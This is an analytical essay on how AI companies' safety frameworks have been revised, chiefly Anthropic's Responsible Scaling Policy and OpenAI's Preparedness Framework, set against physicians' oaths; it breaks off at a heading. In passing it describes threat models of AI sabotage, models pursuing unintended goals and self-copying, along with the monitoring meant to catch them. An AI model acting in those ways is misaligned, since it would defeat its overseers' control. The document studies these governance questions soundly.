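# Weakened AI Safety Commitments and the Case for a Hippocratic Oath in Technology

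## Safety commitments, oaths and what makes a promise binding

A safety commitment is a published promise by a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) to guard against the dangers of its most capable models, or to hold a model back until it can. Companies began to publish such promises in 2023, and several leading companies have since weakened or withdrawn theirs, often citing competitors. One proposed remedy, borrowed from medicine, is an oath, a solemn personal promise usually made before witnesses. The people who build the technology would swear to put public benefit ahead of their own interest or their employer's. With both company policies and personal oaths, it is unclear whether a promise changes what people do once keeping it means losing money, time or a job.

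### How a safety framework works

Most of the companies that make these promises are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A law needs a more precise definition, so California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the online AI policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses computing power. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. Computing power is a rough measure of capability, but a company can usually estimate it before training starts.

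A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares all twelve and lists the dangers they most often cover: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Most of the frameworks follow the same basic sequence, which an invented company can illustrate.

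Suppose a developer called Alder publishes a policy with one capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. A model crosses the threshold if it can give someone with an undergraduate science degree real help in making a biological weapon. Before each release, Alder tests for this by having some novices plan the work with the model and others with only a search engine, and biologists mark both sets of plans. If the model makes a clear difference, the policy requires a filter that blocks dangerous requests and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Alder promises not to release the model if either safeguard is missing. In spring, a new model crosses the threshold. The filter works but the security needs another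 five months, so Alder has to delay the release even though a rival is about to launch.

That final promise, a pause commitment, is the expensive one. Actual frameworks are more complicated. Many provide for tests during training and after release as well as before it, and some commit the company to drawing out everything the model can do, because an inadequate test makes a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, has two levels. A "High" capability requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one requires them during development as well.

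In METR's count of December 2025, all twelve frameworks included safeguards for released models, eleven included security for the weights, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. The commitments that would cost a company more were therefore somewhat less common. However, METR counted only whether a passage exists, and the wording varies a good deal. Meta undertook to "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk, while xAI described procedures that it "may utilize". The count is also out of date, since Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

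### Lowering a safeguard, weakening a commitment, breaking a commitment

To say that a company has "abandoned its safety promises" can mean any of three things, and they do not have the same consequences.

Alder might weaken a safeguard that is already running, either by switching the filter off or by loosening it so that more dangerous requests get through. The risk to the public would rise that day.

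Or Alder might weaken a commitment to future safeguards. It keeps the filter on but rewrites its policy so that the stronger security it had promised for next year's models becomes only an aim. Today's model is as safe as it was, but the public has lost an assurance about a later, more capable one.

Or Alder might break its commitment by releasing the model before finishing the security measures that its policy still requires.

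Anthropic's 2026 revision shows why it helps to distinguish revising a commitment from breaking it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) found that the company had lowered none of its existing safeguards but had weakened a commitment to later ones. For example, it turned protection against theft by state-level attackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. California law also treats revising and breaking differently. According to AGORA's copy of the act, a large developer must comply with its published framework and must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

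A company that expects to breach a commitment can revise it first, so that no breach occurs. Revision is routine. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Many revisions are harmless or improve the policy, and a policy on fast-moving technology needs to be amendable. But a clean record of compliance is weak evidence on its own, because interpreting it requires knowing what the policy said at the time and what it had required a year earlier.

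A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. A company that uses the clause may lower a safeguard, but it does not break its commitment, because the exception was part of the promise from the start.

### The physician's oath

Most proposed oaths in technology are modelled on the Hippocratic oath, a Greek text for new physicians. It is named after Hippocrates, but PBS's *The Hippocratic Oath Today* dates it to about a century after him, and nobody knows who wrote it. In the translation from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM), the physician swears by Apollo, Asclepius and the other gods to treat the sick according to ability and judgement, give no lethal drug, leave surgery to those trained in it, and keep patients' secrets. Much of the text concerns the trade itself. The new physician must honour the teacher like a parent, support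 him in need, teach his sons without a fee, and teach the art to nobody outside the sworn group.

The Hippocratic Oath includes a promise to do patients "no harm or injustice", which follows the duties to the teacher. The phrase "First, do no harm" does not appear in the oath, and this promise is the nearest thing to it. At the end, the person swearing asks for the respect "of all men for all time" if they keep the oath, and for the opposite if they break it.

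Many physicians today swear a newer version of the oath, and many medical schools use the one that the American physician Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964. Green (2017), in *Use of the Hippocratic or other professional oaths in UK medical schools*, recounts that Lasagna removed the gods, the bans on surgery and abortion, and the passages on fees and teachers. He added warmth towards patients, a warning against overtreatment and a duty to prevent disease. He also kept the reward, so physicians who honour the oath may hope for respect in life and affection after death, but he dropped the curse, and the text sets out no consequence for those who break it.

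The other common text is the Declaration of Geneva, which the World Medical Association (WMA) adopted in 1948 after the unethical conduct of physicians under the Nazi regime. *Call for amendment of Declaration of Geneva of the World Medical Association* briefly sets out this history. The WMA has amended the declaration several times since, and Henry, in *Global physician ethics pledge gets biggest makeover in decades*, describes the 2017 revision as the most substantial in nearly 70 years. In the current text of the WMA's *Declaration of Geneva* (1948), the patient's health is the physician's "first consideration", and the physician promises not to use medical knowledge to violate human rights, "even under threat". That clause directly addresses a promise that has become hard to keep, but the declaration backs it only with the physician's honour.

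The oath a new doctor swears depends on the school. Of the 27 UK medical schools that answered Green's survey, 19 required an oath at graduation. Eight of those used their own variant, seven the Declaration of Geneva, three a statement based on the medical regulator's code, and one Lasagna's original. PBS reports a 1993 survey of 150 US and Canadian schools in which only 14 percent of the oaths prohibited euthanasia and 3 percent forbade sexual contact with patients, although the classical text rules out both. Anyone who wants a Hippocratic oath for technologists therefore has to choose which version to copy.

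### Who promises, and to whom

Unlike a physician's oath, which is a promise by one person, a safety framework is a promise by a company. Companies can also make promises as a group. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks.

Personal oaths, company commitments and group promises bind different parties and have different weaknesses. People who swear an oath carry it from job to job, but they cannot commit their employer. If an engineer at Alder who has sworn to protect the public refuses to work on the release, Alder can give the work to somebody else. A company can commit its whole staff, but its managers can later rewrite the policy, and the people who made the promise may have left by the time it has to be kept. A group promise gives each member some assurance that its rivals will accept the same burden, provided it believes they will keep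 their word.

A promise often protects people who can do nothing about a breach. In the classical oath, the physician answers to the gods and owes duties to a teacher; patients benefit but are not parties to it. Müller, Chiodo and Franklin (2021), in *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?*, read the word "covenant" in Lasagna's text as an agreement with fellow physicians and with a national accreditation body. They point out that mathematicians have neither in the same form, since most mathematical societies accredit nobody and the field is a collection of sub-communities, some of which do not even share a degree title. AI developers are in much the same position, since they come from several disciplines and generally need no licence to practise. When a company publishes a safety framework, it posts the document on a website for anyone to read, and no particular reader has a claim on it.

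### Five ways a promise can bind

Five things can hold someone to a promise: conscience, reputation, the risk of losing a job or professional standing, contract, and public law. They differ mainly in who penalizes a breach, and several can apply to the same promise.

Conscience binds people when they would feel guilt or shame at breaking their word even if nobody found out. Many modern medical oaths rely almost entirely on it. Most carry no penalty, according to PBS, and fewer than half make the taker answerable for keeping the pledge. The strength of conscience varies from person to person. *A Revised Hippocratic Oath for the Era of Digital Health* cites an informal 2016 survey of nearly 3,000 physicians and medical students by the medical news site Medscape, in which 39 percent of respondents under 34 found the oath still meaningful, against 70 percent of those aged 65 and over. People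 who find an oath meaningful may still not act on it. A company has no conscience apart from those of the people in it, who may disagree.

Reputation makes a promise binding when people would think worse of whoever broke it and act on that opinion, for example by taking their custom elsewhere, turning down jobs or proposing legislation. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment worked this way, because it raised "the reputational stakes" of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. But this works only if people can see the breach and recognise it as one. A company that reports on itself can hide a failure, and a vague promise gives critics no definite standard to cite. Anthropic's 2026 policy comes with a list of public safety goals. The company has written that these are not hard commitments but that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, so they are binding almost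 entirely through reputation.

Employment or professional standing can make a promise binding when an employer can dismiss people for a breach or a professional body can expel them. The strongest form is professional licensing, where the law allows only qualified people to do certain work and they can lose that right for misconduct. Doctors are the usual example, but their licence does not depend on the oath. The UK's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, uses its own written professional standards, *Good Medical Practice*. *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023* reports that the council does not make the oath a condition of a licence and keeps no record of who has taken it, while 85 percent of the public believe that their own doctors have. The regulator probably deserves some of the credit that people give to the oath. For a technologist without a licence,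 employment can also discourage keeping the oath, since the employer who might punish a breach might just as easily dismiss someone for honouring it.

A contract binds because a particular party gave something in return for the promise and can go to court over a breach. The classical oath was partly like this. The NLM translation includes the phrase "this Oath and this contract", and the oath exchanged medical training for lifelong support. A safety framework usually has no such counterparty. If one of Alder's customers insisted on writing the safeguards into a purchase agreement, that customer could sue over a breach of the agreement, but the people a biological weapon would kill could not.

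Public law binds when the state imposes a duty and an authority can penalise a breach, whether or not any private party complains. A state can make voluntary commitments binding in this way. HCPLive's *Revised Declaration of Geneva Could Replace Hippocratic Oath* notes that the Declaration is part of legally binding codes for physicians in some countries outside the United States. California has done something similar with AI developers' safety frameworks, backed by civil penalties. Its act, as reproduced by AGORA, lists the subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights. The developer still sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards they trigger, but it must then follow its published framework until it publishes a new one.

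## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. Anthropic keeps the old versions online, so readers can trace how the company promised to pause, added exceptions and later removed the promise.

### The promise and its exceptions

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. Anthropic also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to train larger models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for them (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique from his AI newsletter).

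Anthropic's promise had one exception. Williams and Freund recount that the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Ordinary commercial rivalry is far less serious than that.

Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, turned this exception into a competitor clause. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add only a little to the danger. In exchange, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The clause could apply even if the rival was careless rather than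 malicious and no catastrophe was imminent, which is why Williams and Freund regard all of the old commitments as conditional in principle. Yet the opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did not mention the exception and still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

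Anthropic also made smaller changes to its policy in these years. When it released version 2.0, it reviewed its first year under the policy, and its policy page lists where it fell short (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" described in the policy. The company judged the added risk minimal, and it was probably right. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules. The new policy allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and required only informal estimates instead of a specified buffer.

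A March 2025 revision, version 2.1, probably mattered more. It dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had cited a promise of this kind in an online argument about version 1.0. He argued that the pause was real because the company would have to set the conditions for halting beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Two months after the revision, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and according to Williams and Freund, it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

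### What version 3.0 kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every frontier developer should do, and committed unconditionally only to the first. The policy has four capability thresholds, with a plan and a recommendation for each.

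| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause catastrophe, by using the model or stealing it |
| Helping expert-backed teams to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
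| Opportunities for an AI system to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe likelier | Publish the system's capabilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the system will not do so |
| Dramatic acceleration of research, above all AI research | Security research, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour, reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

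The first row contains the firmest unilateral commitment. The ASL-3 protections include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for weapons content), controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security for the model weights. Anthropic already had all of these in place and expected to meet its own recommendation for the industry at that threshold.

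Further down the table, the plan and the recommendation differ. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights, and its Level 4 would protect them against state-level thieves. Williams and Freund equate Level 4 with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic was bound to meet before going further. Version 3.0 includes Level 4 only as a recommendation, in the right-hand column. For the research threshold, Anthropic wrote that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI so advanced.

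Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model over the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches them. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so but not necessarily a delay.

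These clauses reverse the old default. Under a policy like version 2.0, Alder, the invented developer whose security is five months late, has to wait unless it can point to a rival that is moving ahead without protections. Under one like version 3.0, Alder may release its model unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are all safe. Companies seldom know much about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, so many cases will fall under the new default of going ahead.

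The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was approaching. The lower of the old policy's two thresholds for AI research, AI R&D-4, applied to a model able to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Crossing it obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added on its policy page that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both thresholds with one close to the old upper threshold. It applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. However, Anthropic had already done part of what the old rule would have required by publishing a report on the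 risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold to be crossed.

### Reports and goals in place of a limit

Anthropic offered more disclosure in return for removing the limit. It promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If that judgement relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to the board, must approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August bases its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, on eight separate claims. It also lists ways those claims might be wrong and includes a review by Claude.

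The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic grades in public. It has met some of them. By April it had launched its planned security research projects, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" in that goal, so it had not picked an easy target, but it both set the goal and judged that it had met it.

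Outside review is required only when a report covers a model over the research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's own officers, board or trust decide whether that is so. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements.

Later versions both strengthened and weakened these checks. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the trust to demand an outside review and to veto the choice of reviewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, requires the company to disclose each redaction, but it no longer requires that all staff with regular clearance see the complete report. At least 200 employees must see it, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of the material. However, employees who have read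 the complete report are among the few people who can notice if the public version is misleading.

### A threshold that kept moving

The research threshold triggers outside review and both promises to delay. Anthropic defined it three times in under five months.

The February wording, "two years of progress in one", was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubles researchers' productivity or that it doubles the pace at which AI itself improves, and the second is much harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopts the second meaning. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 9-fold (3 × 3) in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so doubling the rate of progress means growing 81-fold in one year. Anthropic also added an alternative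 test, which a model passes if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

In April the comparison was with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help. In July it added a comparison with the fastest sustained pace it had seen without such help. The addition can change the result. Suppose progress was 9-fold a year before AI tools, would have slowed to 3-fold without them, and stays at 9-fold with them. Two years at the slower pace also come to 9-fold, so AI has doubled the rate and the April comparison is satisfied. The July comparison is not, because it requires 81-fold growth in a year.

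Anthropic accepts this consequence because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue as before. That is a sensible reason, and the company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". But Anthropic wrote both clarifications, both made the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic is also the company that has to apply it.

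### Anthropic's reasons

In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) first defends the old policy. It says that because it could not launch certain models without ASL-3 safeguards, it developed better classifiers than it otherwise would have, "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same principles. The account is plausible, although Anthropic has an interest in presenting its own policy as a success. It suggests that a promise tied to a product launch can change what a company builds, at least while keeping it is affordable.

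Anthropic says that capability thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are out before such studies finish. This ambiguity is a weak reason for removing the pause, because Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway when in doubt. The ambiguity mainly hurt its attempts to persuade other companies and governments to act.

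Anthropic had also hoped that governments would be helping to provide the most demanding safeguards by the time they were due, but it found that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It argues that a single company cannot provide some of these safeguards alone, and gives the example of RAND's Level 5 security, which RAND itself calls "currently not possible". However, the standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations is Level 4, and the post offers no comparable evidence that Level 4 is unachievable.

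Anthropic's main argument in the policy is about competition. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training and denied that the change was a U-turn, in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces. But Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected too great a disadvantage, not because it already faced one.

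Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. As Mowshowitz summarises his objection, companies know too little to choose binding commitments well and will come to regret some of them. Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to slow down merely because it could not prevent the theft of its model weights, even beyond the upper research threshold. Williams and Freund report a further argument, that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if doing so may force it to stop.

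### Weakened or broken?

Judging by the texts, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and weakened its promise to pause without breaking it, because it rewrote the policy before it had to choose between pausing and continuing without adequate safeguards.

Mowshowitz nevertheless maintains that Anthropic "importantly broke promises", citing statements by its employees. When a critic complained that version 1.0 did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. People made decisions based on that understanding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that the company used the apparent firmness of its commitments to recruit people worried about safety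 and to dismiss critics.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for revision, and Hubinger says he claimed only that the lines were clear, not that they would stay fixed. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, thinks critics have taken Hubinger's comment out of context. But he concedes that much of the text of version 1.0, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than was warranted. He calls this poor judgement, including his own. He also recalls that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 starting in January 2025. Anthropic later issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 still opened with the old pledge.

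So the charge of a broken promise has some force when applied to the informal assurance that the policy would hold even when it became difficult to keep. Habryka's count is one man's recollection, but Thomas's admission makes the general picture credible. The critics are not asking for the old policy back. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to bear the consequences of having made the promise. Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change early.

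Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because it made the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, but they came to support it after studying it more closely. They described three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused when required, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and then used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they think was best. They also valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They changed their minds partly because they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause. If well-informed readers already doubted the promise that much, removing it did less harm, but the promise had also been less effective than it appeared.

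They still worry that other companies might cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without adding any disclosure, and that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest easy remedies that Anthropic could have adopted alone, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without a fixed line that stops development, danger may rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

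### The threshold reached, November 2026

The revised policy had its first serious test that autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

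Five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which based this conclusion on the company's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself. The announcement lends some support to the argument about incentives, since the company declared that it had crossed a threshold once doing so no longer forced it to stop. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause if it crossed the upper threshold without the matching safeguards, unless it invoked the competitor clause.

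On 18 November a group of researchers and public figures, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, signed a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the loss of the pause commitment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for the same race, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). These protests show that Anthropic had lost goodwill, but they add no new evidence about the policy.

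In his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies that his strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI (Amodei, 2026). He says that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants laws to slow it. He also reports that outside evaluators with access like that of employees have begun work at the company. If Anthropic no longer believed that it could build AI safely, he writes, "we would stop". This resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, but there is no published test for when it would apply.

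Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models as well. Version 3.1 of its policy had left it free to do this but did not oblige it to, so a company can evidently hold back without a binding promise. It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. The delay was short, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant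 loss to itself, and this delay does not clearly meet that test. Version 3.4, still the current policy on 2 December, does not oblige Anthropic to wait beyond January unless it has clear evidence that it leads the field or strong evidence that its rivals are safer.

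## Changed promises at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish safety frameworks too, and each makes the company's conduct depend partly on what other developers do. All three companies have also relaxed their limits on military use. They gave various reasons for these changes, some unrelated to competition.

### OpenAI's release limit

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first framework in December 2023. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research unaided. The company would measure each risk before and after adding safeguards. With safeguards in place, it could release only models that scored "medium" or below, and continue developing only those that scored "high"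 or below. The framework had no competitor clause.

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It has only two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. OpenAI may release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

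Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's old refusal to release any model above medium risk with its new willingness to consider releasing "high risk" models if it took appropriate precautions. This contrast makes the change look larger than it was, because OpenAI had changed what "high" meant. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, has a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and a filter that blocks almost every such request. Alder could probably release the model under either version of the policy, since the 2023 limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

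OpenAI gave up a written standard for that remaining risk. In 2023, it defined "medium" risk for each area. For weapons, "medium" meant that a model gave meaningful extra help only to people who were already experts. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and senior management decides. The panel also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, so a careless rival can affect even an ordinary release decision.

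OpenAI moved some of the thresholds too, though not all in the same direction. One test for critical cyber capability used to require a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". It now requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model triggers the strictest rules sooner. The threshold for AI research is probably harder to reach than before. The 2023 framework gave the example of a model that independently found and confirmed a twofold gain in computing efficiency, while version 2 requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI also weakened a promise of outside checks. In 2023 it said independent third parties would audit its evaluations, but version 2 provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable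 testers are available.

OpenAI said it dropped the lower grades because they played no part in its decisions. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the worst risks, with stronger requirements for safeguards. Neither explanation mentions commercial pressure as a reason for changing the release rule.

### The competitor clause and its conditions

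Version 2 does mention competitors in a new section on "marginal risk". If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

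Fortune wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause itself also requires OpenAI to have some safeguards and announce the change, but a rival can trigger it without releasing anything. OpenAI's own announcement mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system.

The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is the most useful condition, since outsiders could see whether OpenAI had complied. Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival is a low bar if the rival has none. OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen, at a time when it would have a commercial reason to answer no.

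### Persuasion leaves the framework

In 2023, OpenAI rated a model's persuasion risk as high if the model could match a "country-wide change agent", and as critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI argued that the problem did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

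Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who criticised Anthropic's revision, disputes this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but denies that this excuses OpenAI, citing the old definition of critical risk. His objection is reasonable, because a model that could talk almost anyone into anything could cause severe harm by many routes, and a ban on campaigning would cover few of them. OpenAI's argument fits the persuasive ability of 2025 models better than the extreme case the old threshold described.

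OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers harmful manipulation. A company can therefore drop a risk from its voluntary policy and still have to address it by law.

### The mission statement and the preparedness team

OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its US tax filings. The earlier version described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". Critics noticed that the new version dropped "safely" and the clause about financial return. The change is weak evidence of a retreat, since OpenAI had used nearly the same short wording in its 2018 charter. Version 2 of the framework also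 opens with this wording, and adds a commitment to develop AI safely in the next sentence. A mission statement is also too general for anyone to show that a particular release breached it.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised a dedicated preparedness team that would run evaluations, forecast risks and report every month. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

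In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate risks, so the disagreement is largely about whether that still amounts to a preparedness team. The Next Web notes that the arrangement has the advantage of putting the people who assess a danger next to the engineers who can reduce it. But the assessors may work for managers who want to launch the product. The reorganisation did not stop OpenAI from acting on a warning in August, but that is only one case.

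### The August pause

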